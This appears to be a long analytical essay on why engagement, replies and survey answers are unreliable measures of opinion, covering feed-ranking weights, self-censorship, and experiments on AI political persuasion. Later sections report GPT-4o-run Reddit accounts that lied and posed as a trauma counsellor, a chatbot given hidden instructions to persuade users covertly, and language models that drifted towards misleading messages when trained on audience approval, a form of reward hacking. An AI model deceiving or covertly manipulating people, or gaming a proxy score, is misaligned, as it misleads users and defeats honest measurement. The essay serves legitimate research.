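A government that has no means of watching people can still get them to censor themselves if they believe that AI sees everything. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this a "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could be watching any inmate at any time. The bluff saves money, but it makes public calm a less reliable sign of what people think, because the number who stay silent now depends on how powerful they think the software is. If they see it fail, some may speak up even though neither their opinions nor the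 real risk has changed.

### What a dictator can still find out

Rulers know that frightened people hide their views, and have other ways to learn them. Farrell mentions opinion polls that only officials may read and petition systems for citizens' complaints. A government can also deliberately tolerate some criticism. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) argues that China leaves the internet open enough to keep the central government informed, while preventing the internet from becoming a "liberation technology". *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), a paper on censorship and language models, cites a study whose title sums up the same policy: Chinese censorship "allows government criticism but silences collective expression".

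A government can learn more from these sources about local problems than about opposition to its rule. When a woman complains online that the mayor's cousin won a road contract, Beijing learns something useful about the mayor, which it may welcome. It also learns from protests over unpaid wages, pollution and land seizures, which PRIO says continue to break out. But a man who wants the ruling party gone has no safe way to tell it so. Even if a poll's results are kept from the public, he has to give his answer to a stranger who could report him. The government can therefore know very little about how many people would join a protest against it.

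The economist David Yang (2024) argues in *China: Autocracy 2.0* that China has handled the problem better than earlier dictatorships, which relied on coercion and therefore had little information. He says China has given people economic reasons to support the government and has used its bureaucracy and technology to manage information. This is a serious objection to the idea that all dictators are poorly informed. It also implies that how much they know depends on how much they rely on fear, and Yang warns that China could return to the older pattern as growth slows.

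### When silence is the goal

There is also evidence that AI can help a government keep control whether or not it understands its citizens. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2021) found that local unrest in China led to more government purchases of facial-recognition AI, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. Because the finding is about unrest, it can't show how people felt. In Kuran's model, the cameras may have raised everyone's threshold for protesting while private anger stayed the same or grew. A government that only wants to prevent protests has little reason to care about that anger, at least until something lowers the thresholds again.

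If a government wants to stop people from organising, silence is the result it intended, and software that scores silence as a success is correct. Rulers often want to know what people think, because hidden anger can bring them down, and much of the case against "authoritarian AI" assumes that they do. But a ruler who can keep people from seeing others gather in the square can survive for a long time without knowing what they think of him.

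Authorities in democracies can also silence people, intentionally or not. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) models people who choose how much dissent to show based on the punishment they expect from an authority that adapts to their behaviour. Its American examples include the FBI's millions of warrantless searches of Americans' communications and the 2025 executive orders against diversity programmes in the federal government. When people censor themselves in such settings, the authority gains some control over them without having to punish anyone. American critics can usually still sue, publish or vote, so fear hides less of what they think. But a federal employee who worries about her job may be as quiet in a staff survey as the nurse was about the minister.

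The misreading can begin when one office uses another's numbers. Suppose a government is raising the pension age. The interior ministry wants fewer angry posts about it, threatens a few of the people who write them, and correctly records that the number of angry posts has halved. The pensions ministry sees the same figure, takes it as proof that its messages have won people over, and raises the pension age again.

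## Engagement as a measure of approval

In a democracy, people can usually insult a minister online without risking prison, so senders there have many more reactions to learn from. But engagement doesn't always mean approval. When social media companies decide how many other people will see a candidate's post, they count comments like "shame on you" and forwards meant as a joke.

### How a feed ranks posts

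A social media feed is a ranked list. According to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* (2025), people write about 400 million posts a day on X, formerly Twitter, and each user reads only a few hundred. Adam Mosseri, who then ran Facebook's News Feed, described the ranking process in *News Feed Ranking in Three Minutes Flat* (2018). The software gathers the posts a person could see, collects data about them, predicts how the person will react to each one, and turns the predictions into a score. In simplified form,

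score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(emoji reaction) + w₃ × P(comment) + …

Each P is the predicted probability that this reader will react in that way, and each w is a weight that the company chooses. The highest-scoring posts go to the top. The formula does not account for whether the reader will be glad to have seen the post, although some companies now add predicted answers to survey questions.

### Thirty points for a comment

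In January 2018, Facebook changed its feed to favour what it called "meaningful social interactions". Mark Zuckerberg said the aim was to bring friends and family closer and improve users' well-being. Internal documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021 show that Facebook was also responding to a fall in comments, likes and reshares through 2017. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* lists the points Facebook assigned for the first half of 2018.

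| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that Facebook gave a post 30 points for a "significant" comment and for some event replies. A comment was significant if it had at least about five words, whatever they were. Facebook multiplied the points by 0.5 if the two people only shared a group and by 0.3 if they were strangers, so a stranger who wrote "You should be ashamed of this" added 9 points to a post. If a friend's interactions counted in full, a friend's like added 1 point and the same insult from a friend added 30.

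Suppose a town councillor has written two posts, and the software predicts how 1,000 of her friends would react to each.

| | Library reopening | Attack on a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 100 (100 points) | 10 (10 points) |
| Angry reactions | 0 | 12 (60 points) |
| Friendly comments | 2 (60 points) | 0 |
| Angry comments | 0 | 8 (240 points) |
| Total | 160 points | 310 points |

The library post pleases about 100 people and the attack annoys about 20, but the attack scores almost twice as high.

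Facebook's staff had little more than a month to choose the weights. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also used experiments, in which some posts got extra likes or comments, to predict how much more people would then write. These are reasonable ways to find out what keeps friends talking, but they can't show whether a reader who leaves an angry comment on a party's page wants to see more from that party.

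### The angry face

Facebook's emoji reactions included "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry". *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that from 2017 Facebook counted each one as five likes when ranking posts, on the theory that choosing an emoji takes more effort and so shows a stronger response. Zuckerberg once encouraged users to click the angry face to show that they disliked something. Users who did this made Facebook more likely to show them similar posts.

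The Cato Institute objected that the extra weight applied to every emoji and that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry". The objection is correct about total points. A 2020 document counted 63 billion likes, 11 billion loves and 429 million angry reactions a week. At five points per emoji, angry reactions would have produced less than 2% of the points from the three. But Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, toxic political posts and low-quality news. A reaction that is rare overall can still determine which of these posts rank highest.

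Facebook cut the weight of all emoji reactions to four likes in 2018 and to one and a half in 2020. In September 2020 it reduced the weight of the angry reaction to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two likes. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and were as active as before. The change to the angry reaction may not account for the whole improvement, because Facebook adjusted other signals around the same time. For example, it stopped counting one-character comments, which had been worth 15 likes each.

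Removing the points for angry faces leaves the larger reward for angry comments in place. If the other weights stay the same, the councillor's attack falls from 310 points to 250, which is still more than the library's 160.

### What parties learned to post

Publishers and parties adjusted to Facebook's new ranking. In autumn 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that it was rewarding divisive posts. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying. It drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed for publishing it.

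Hagey and Horwitz describe an internal Facebook report from April 2019 on how political parties had reacted to the platform's new ranking. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the ranking had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties said they tried to avoid harsh attacks on opponents, but that these attacks got the most engagement and "you use what works". These are the parties' own accounts, and a party that has been running a nasty campaign has a motive to blame Facebook. But Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India, and its data scientists had separately concluded that the new ranking was having unhealthy effects on politics and news.

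A party can also mistake wider distribution for greater approval. Suppose its post about school meals reaches 10,000 people and gets 200 likes. Its post attacking an opponent draws a burst of angry comments, so the ranking software shows it to 100,000 people, and it gets 1,000 likes. The party sees five times as many likes on the attack, although only 1% of the people who saw it liked it, compared with 2% for the school meals post.

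### Negative headlines

Senders who choose messages by clicks can drift towards negativity even when a platform's formula doesn't favour it. Upworthy, a website known for viral headlines, routinely showed different headlines for the same story to random groups of readers. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) drew on records of 22,743 of these experiments and analysed the 12,448 that met its criteria, which covered more than 205 million views.

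The researchers counted positive and negative words with LIWC, the word list used in the Facebook emotion experiment. In a headline of average length, each negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These changes are relative to an average rate of 1.39%, so over 100,000 views, one more negative word would mean about 1,422 clicks instead of 1,390.

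The headlines in each test led to the same story, so the result can't come from bad news being more important than good news. The effect of a single word is small, and other features of a headline often matter more. In one test, four headlines that each contained a negative word had click-through rates from 0.66% to 1.10%. But small advantages can add up over many rounds of testing.

People click on a story before they read it, so their clicks can't show what they thought of it. If a reader clicks expecting news of a disaster and finds a dull article, a system that treats clicks as approval still records a success.

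### What Twitter users said they wanted

Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden found in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (2021) that hostile political posts tend to get more engagement. Their evidence was correlational, so it could not show how much of the hostility in people's feeds came from ranking software and how much came from people's decisions to follow angry accounts.

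*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) describes a study designed to separate engagement from approval. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had selected for each person, while hiding the screen so that nobody saw them early. The team also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they rated the emotions it expressed and the emotions they felt, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

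The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the newest ones, in standard deviations.

| | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

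Across all topics, people slightly preferred the tweets Twitter's algorithm chose to the newest ones, so engagement was somewhat useful as a guide to what they wanted. On politics, however, the algorithm chose much angrier tweets, and people wanted them less than the newest ones. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. A company that looked only at time spent would have missed the algorithm's failure on politics, the topic that matters to a campaign.

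Milli and colleagues also ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by whether the person wanted to see more like them. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side was about as common as in the algorithm's feed. People's stated wishes are therefore biased too, although a set of only 20 tweets may have included few polite ones from the other side.

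The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the team observed their feeds at only one point in time. A later study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the problem continued after Twitter became X. In that study, 715 American users of X reported how much they cared about values such as tradition and caring for others, and an AI model rated which values the posts in their feeds expressed. Users' values correlated at 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with the values that the algorithm promoted.

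Replies may explain part of the gap. People mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but their replies were almost unrelated to them. Ranking code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Someone who keeps arguing with posts she detests may therefore get more of them. Epstein and colleagues say this explanation still needs testing. Their own evidence on replies is limited, because only about 65 of the 961 reactions they recorded (6.8%) were replies. The weights may also have changed, because X published a new version of its ranking code in January 2026, according to PPC Land.

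### Why people keep scrolling

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after a guest empties it. The guest may have hoped the host would take the bowl away. The host means well but assumes that people want whatever they consume.

Their model divides a user into two selves. The reflective self decides whether to visit the site and has some idea of how much it wants to see. The impulsive self reacts to each item, and if the item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one without thinking about leaving. The average session is then

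items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

Here q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more, and p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self. v is the value of a wanted item, and W is what the user could have gained by doing something else in the same time. The terms with q describe the part of the session that the user wants, and the terms with p describe the part that continues on impulse, when the user gains nothing and loses W on every item.

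Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.9, and the company gradually makes its posts harder to resist.

| Chance that an item hooks the user (p) | Items viewed | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.909 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

Sessions get longer until a visit is no longer worthwhile, and then the user quits. If the company maximizes the number of items viewed, it will stop at 20, where the user gains nothing. But it could also reach 20 by improving its posts. If p stays at 0 and q rises to 0.95, the user views 20 items and the benefit is 20. The company can't distinguish these two outcomes by session length.

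Posts that are harder to resist can also be better. Suppose v rises steadily from 2 towards 3 as p rises from 0 towards 1. The user's benefit then grows at first and peaks at nearly 15, when the user views about 12 items. A company that maximizes engagement would keep raising p until the user viewed about 29 items and again gained nothing.

The model assumes that what users say they want on reflection is what they really want, which is debatable. People who say they want fewer celebrity videos may be describing the person they would like to be. The model also explains mindless scrolling better than it explains arguing. For example, a nurse who spends ten minutes correcting a false post about vaccines may later think the time was well spent and still despise the post.

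### Candidates who post like influencers

Strategists in both American parties advise candidates to film themselves talking casually to the camera, as influencers do. The theory is that viewers will feel they know the candidate and then support them. In *Should Candidates Campaign Like Influencers?*, Sui (2026) tested this with two experiments and 16,572 Instagram Reels (short videos) from 200 accounts of state legislative candidates.

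Many candidates followed the advice to use informal visuals, which predicted higher engagement, but few addressed their audience as if they had a personal bond, as influencers do. In the experiments, Sui used AI-generated campaign videos that varied the visual style and the wording that suggested a personal bond, but kept the candidate's face, voice and message the same. Neither element made people feel closer to the candidate, and both made the candidate seem less competent.

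AI-generated videos were useful here because real candidates who post casually may also be younger, funnier or better known. Sui mentions Zohran Mamdani, whose short videos were a celebrated part of his successful campaign for mayor of New York, and notes that such politicians' style is hard to separate from their charisma and the places where they ran. The experiments avoid this problem, but they measure impressions of a candidate rather than votes.

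One candidate for the South Carolina House of Representatives told Sui, "Likes aren't votes." Software that learned from Instagram engagement would favour the informal visuals, but its data would not show the loss of perceived competence.

### The case for engagement

The best argument for engagement is that companies get it quickly and cheaply for every post, while few users answer surveys or press "show less". *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* points out that a goal such as keeping users entertained is too vague to determine which post a person should see next. The software needs a number, and a poor signal for every post may be more useful than a good one for a tiny fraction. Milli and colleagues recommend using people's stated preferences alongside engagement data, not in place of it.

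Engagement also seems to predict some outcomes companies care about. Metz describes an internal note from November 2019 in which Facebook staff wrote that the 2018 ranking change had increased daily users and revenue. But the change reduced daily use on Android phones in India, and by early 2019 the ranking team no longer considered it an effective way to increase visits. Facebook's surveys from summer 2018 also found that many users thought their feeds had got worse, even though the change increased daily users overall.

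Some kinds of engagement are better evidence of approval than others. In the study of X, likes and reposts had correlations of 0.22 to 0.41 with people's values. A campaign will learn more by counting likes and reposts separately from replies than by adding all engagement together. These results do not show that engagement predicts votes or donations.

Campaigns also seek engagement because platforms show people more of what gets reactions. Campaigns & Elections' *Five Ways to Win Voters on TikTok* advises that "even negative engagement extends reach". In Campaigns & Elections' *How Mamdani's Campaign Used a New Instagram Feature*, a consultant to the campaign says that videos the campaign showed to non-followers got hundreds of thousands or even millions of views, and attracted new followers at ten times the rate of the original posts. She is describing her own work, but voters do need to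 see a little-known candidate before they can support him.

Reach can make up for a less persuasive message. Suppose a formal video reaches 10,000 voters and wins 20 votes per 1,000 viewers, or 200 in all. An informal one wins only 8 per 1,000 but reaches 50,000 voters, so it brings in 400. If the informal style instead makes the candidate look so unserious that the video loses 2 votes per 1,000, the result is a net loss of 100 votes, even though the campaign sees the same 50,000 views.

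## What experiments on AI political messages measure

Researchers who study persuasion ask people what they think and compare the answers with those of a control group, so they don't have to rely on views or likes.

### The standard experiment

To test a chatbot that argues for free bus travel, researchers might recruit 2,000 people and ask each of them how strongly they support free buses, on a scale from 0 to 100. They would then randomly assign half to talk to the chatbot and half to have a chat about gardening, and ask everyone the question again.

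| | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| Chat about buses | 45 | 57 |
| Chat about gardening | 45 | 47 |

Researchers attribute only 10 points of the 12-point rise to the chatbot's arguments, because the gardening group rose by 2 points without hearing any. Answering the first question may have made people think about buses, or chatting with a friendly machine may have put them in a generous mood. Researchers call the gardening chat an active control. They may question both groups again weeks or months later to see how much of the effect remains.

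Experiments on AI political messages measure persuasion better than replies or clicks do, because the researchers question everyone who took part, including people who would never have answered a campaign's text. They also ask about the policy rather than the message. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* points out that people can come to like a message more without changing their minds about the policy.

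### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

Older language models, from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, persuaded people about as well as human writers did. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found an average difference of 0.02 standard deviations between the two. This figure compares AI messages with human ones, so it doesn't show whether either had an effect. Results varied between studies far more than chance would explain. One study measured how effective people thought a message was, and Hölbling and colleagues warn that such ratings may overstate a message's real effect.

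Newer models have been more persuasive than expert humans in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, each participant rated a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a partner for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The partner was an AI or a human, and participants were not told which. The control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

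| Persuader | Points gained over the control group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win £1,000. During the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI and looked up what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

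The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. The AI did no better than the coached debaters when the team limited it to human length and speed. The limit also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the different kinds of persuader, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants could barely tell when a partner was making things up. So a real change of opinion doesn't show that the audience has learned something true.

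The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21p and the canvassers by 7p. Actual donations are better evidence than stated intentions, but people may be more willing to give away a pound that a researcher has just given them than to make a monthly payment from their own account.

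Changing opinions and prompting action may also need different messages. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 14,779 participants in which AI persuaded people to sign real petitions and donate to charity. The researchers found no evidence that AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were correlated. A charity that chooses a chatbot for how well it changes opinions might not get the one that raises the most money.

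### Voters in three elections

*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports on a study in *Nature* in which David Rand, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues randomly assigned voters to chatbots that argued for one of the leading candidates. Two months before the 2024 US election, in a sample of more than 2,300 people, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. A chatbot arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. In 2025, similar chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points in samples of 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles.

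The chatbot conversations had about four times the effect on Trump voters that traditional ads tested in 2016 and 2020 had. But according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the conversations in the American experiment seldom changed how people planned to vote, and the effects had weakened a month later. For example, a Trump supporter whose rating of Harris rises from 5 to 9 would still vote for Trump. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain notes that the researchers did not measure actual votes.

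### Politeness, fading and people who quit

A survey answer is still an expressed attitude, because the researcher sees it. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that participants in the *Nature* study knew the AI would try to persuade them. They could therefore guess what result the researchers were looking for, and some may have moved their answers a few points to be helpful. The control group chatted about gardening and got no such hint, so subtracting its answers does not remove this error.

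The evidence suggests that such politeness does not distort results much. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites a test by Mummolo and Peterson with over 12,000 participants, in which telling people the hypothesis did not change the results. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), a field experiment during the 2024 US election, used official records to identify participants who falsely said they had voted. The measured effects were nearly the same for them as for people who told the truth, even though people who give one flattering answer might be expected to give others.

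Most of the measured change wears off. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the earlier study of 19 models, found that 36–42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In the study that tested the debaters, 2,782 participants answered questions again after five to ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

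Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain as politeness. Their argument is persuasive for the 1.9 points that remained. The other 11 points could reflect sincere opinions that faded, polite answers that people had no reason to repeat, or both. Either way, a campaign should expect conversations it holds in January to have little effect in November.

People who quit midway cause a different error. Suppose that of 1,000 people who talk to a chatbot, 900 move 4 points towards its view. The other 100 find it so irritating that they move 20 points the other way and close the window. The average change is 1.6 points, but researchers who measure only those who stayed will report 4. The questionnaire given before the chat shows whether the quitters already opposed the chatbot's view, but not how the chat changed their opinions.

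In the debater and canvasser experiments, between 3.5% and 5% of participants left before the final question. In two of the four experiments, fewer people left the AI and control groups than the groups with human partners. To check how much this could affect the results, the team assumed that the extra people who stayed had been the most persuaded and recalculated without them. The AI was still more persuasive than the human partners.

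Attention is the hardest problem, because these researchers paid participants about £12 an hour for it. Money can't be the whole reason people kept talking, since participants in the 19-model study could collect their fee after two exchanges, yet the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. But they had all signed up for a study and set aside time for it, unlike people who receive a campaign text.

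### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant resembling ChatGPT and emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, of whom 4,423 enrolled. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups.

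For 1,422 participants, the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. It was told to do this in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used the assistant without the instruction. At the end of the eight weeks, one of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

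| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Equivalent change in a vote on the policy | 1 point | 21 points |
| 95% confidence interval for that vote | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The 1-point figure could easily be due to chance. The evidence for a small real effect comes from a more precise attitude scale that combined three questions, and that result only just met the usual threshold for statistical significance.

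The covert assistant raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to it never saw the subject mentioned. Exposure was this low even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics for all users, which they did because only a third of the covert group had encountered the subject in the first five weeks. Low exposure explains only part of the weak result. Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of just 0.068 standard deviations on people who did receive an argument because of the hidden instruction. A passing remark about basic income in a chat about rent is much less persuasive than a conversation devoted to it.

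The comparison partly favours the open conversation because researchers surveyed people minutes after it, while some of the covert remarks were weeks old. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for a covert remark in the last 24 hours, the covert effect was larger, at 0.099 standard deviations, but less than a third of the open one. If the 21 points faded as much as the AI's effect did in the debater study's follow-up, about 3 would remain after several months. Velez and colleagues had planned to survey everyone again four weeks later, but cancelled because the first covert effect was so small.

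People in the covert group were more likely to say that the assistant seemed biased and was trying to persuade them, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Yet they sent about as many messages as everyone else, so a company that tracked only message counts would have missed their annoyance. The researchers paid all participants $4 for each week with at least ten conversations, which may have kept annoyed users from using the assistant less.

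### Influence outside experiments

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked in the US midterms for the persuasive effects that AI has in experiments and found none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that and lost heavily, and the polls had underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. One campaign used a chatbot to text voters, and 1.7% replied. Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because the participants have already agreed to listen.

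Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, similarly argues that getting people's attention is harder than changing their minds once they are listening. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48–75 per persuaded voter once the cost of reaching people is included, compared with $100 for traditional methods. A campaign would welcome that saving, but it lowers the cost of what campaigns already do more than it gives them a new ability.

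Both sides may be right, because a large effect on a few people can change a population's average only slightly. If a campaign texts 100,000 voters and 1.7% reply, it has 1,700 conversations. Even if each had the full 21-point effect, the campaign would gain about 357 votes, or 0.36 points across everyone it texted.

The midterm results are also weaker evidence than they seem. They concern ads, and in the 19-model study, a conversation was 41–52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model. Republicans might have lost by more without their ads, but there was no holdout group of similar districts for comparison. Most importantly, polls that miss by four points cannot detect a one-point effect. The public record makes a ten-point swing from AI persuasion hard to believe, but it would look much the same whether AI had moved a race by one point or not at all.

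Experiments may underestimate what AI can do. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, describes a covert test by Zurich researchers on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to argue with them. Accounts run by GPT-4o were more persuasive than about 98% of users. In an earlier OpenAI test, contractors rated similar arguments, and the model ranked above about 78% of users. The Reddit accounts lied freely, and one posed as a trauma counsellor. Research ethics would normally forbid this, but would not restrain a dishonest campaign. Linch still doubts that AI has had large effects outside experiments so far. People on the forum had also asked for an argument, so the test does not show that AI can get the attention of people who have not.

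AI's opportunities to persuade voters could still grow. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for one week in September 2026, when about 0.5% of American conversations with its chatbot Claude were about elections or voting. They add that even an effect as small as the one they found could matter in a close race.

### How a few missing replies can hide a one-point effect

An automated messaging system has to detect effects of about this size, usually from the small share of people who reply. Suppose a campaign has three lists of 100,000 voters. Half the voters on each list support its candidate, and 2% of each side normally reply when a text asks whom they support. The campaign sends its usual text to the first list and a different new text to each of the other two. Text A gains the candidate 1,000 supporters. Text B loses 1,000 and also lowers the reply rate among opponents from 2%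 to 1.8%.

| | Usual text | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True support | 50% | 51% | 49% |
| Replies from supporters | 1,000 | 1,020 | 980 |
| Replies from opponents | 1,000 | 980 | 918 |
| Support among replies | 50% | 51% | 51.6% |

The software would choose text B, which loses the candidate votes. A small change in who replies can cause this kind of mistake. If a text changed nobody's mind but stopped 40 of the 50,000 opponents from replying, support among the replies would still rise to 51%. A large false effect would require a much bigger change. For an ineffective text to appear to gain 21 points, about 590 of the 1,000 opponents who normally reply would have to stop.

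Velez and colleagues could take a 1-point estimate seriously because they knew whom they had surveyed. About 81% of people in each of the three groups answered the final survey, and the researchers found no sign that the kinds of people who dropped out differed between groups.

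## Training language models on audience reactions

In the last example, the campaign that chose text B lost 1,000 supporters, but it could have gone back to its usual text the next day. If it had also trained a language model on the replies, the model would have learned to write new texts that discouraged opponents from replying, and each round of training would have strengthened that tendency.

Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Its usual wording is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Machine-learning researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score at the expense of what its designers wanted.

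### Choosing the best of 100 messages

Suppose a campaign tests 100 drafts. Each has a true effect on opinion, T, which the campaign can't see, and a score, P, such as the share of friendly replies. The score is the true effect plus an error:

P = T + E

The error covers everything that changes the score without changing opinion, such as a joke that makes people reply or a threat that keeps critics quiet. T and E are both zero for the average draft. If they follow bell curves (in technical terms, if they are jointly normal), the expected true effect of a draft with score p is

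expected T = p × (Var T + Cov) / (Var T + Var E + 2 Cov)

Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation, and measures how much drafts differ. Cov is the covariance, which is negative if the least persuasive drafts tend to have the largest errors in their favour.

Suppose the true effects of drafts have a standard deviation of 1 and the model's errors have a standard deviation of 2. If effects and errors are unrelated, true effects account for 1/5 of the variance in predicted scores. The highest-scoring of 100 drafts will score about 5.6 above the mean on average, so its expected true effect is about 1.1 above the mean. A campaign that trusts the score will overestimate the draft's advantage about fivefold on average, although the draft is still expected to be better than average.

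If some drafts intimidate critics, they harden opinion against the candidate, which lowers T, and stop critics from replying, which raises E. With a covariance of −1.5 between T and E, the fraction becomes (1 − 1.5) / (1 + 4 − 3), or −1/4. The highest-scoring of 100 drafts then scores about 3.5, but its T is about 0.9 below the average draft's.

| Drafts tested | Errors unrelated to truth: score | True effect | Intimidation: score | True effect |
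|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.4 | +0.7 | 2.2 | −0.5 |
| 100 | 5.6 | +1.1 | 3.5 | −0.9 |
| 10,000 | 8.6 | +1.7 | 5.4 | −1.4 |

With intimidation, testing more drafts makes the campaign worse off. This happens whenever, on average, error adds more than one point to a draft's score for each point of true effect the draft loses. The scores form a bell curve whether or not this is happening, so the campaign can't detect it from them.

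Selecting the highest-scoring drafts can also help at first and then do harm as the selection gets stricter. Imagine 1,000 drafts, of which 990 are honest and have scores that match their true effect. The other ten each contain an invented fact that puts them at the top of the ranking, although their true effect is one point below average. The top 100 drafts are still about 1.5 points better than average as a group, but the top ten are all drafts with an invented fact.

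### Twenty invented voters

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when a model learns from a simulated audience, meaning language models prompted to react as members of the public would. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. The model wrote two versions of each text. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 people with different biographies, each of whom wrote down some thoughts and chose a version.

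El and Zou used these choices to train models in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, they trained the model to imitate the version most of the 20 had chosen and discarded the other. In text feedback, they also trained it to predict what each of the 20 had written about the two versions. They then tested the models on 1,024 new items per task and had GPT-4o check the messages for misleading claims. The models had instructions to stay truthful throughout.

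The table shows the results for text feedback. A model that had learned nothing would win 50% of choices against its untrained self.

| Task and model | Choices won | Misleading messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
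| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

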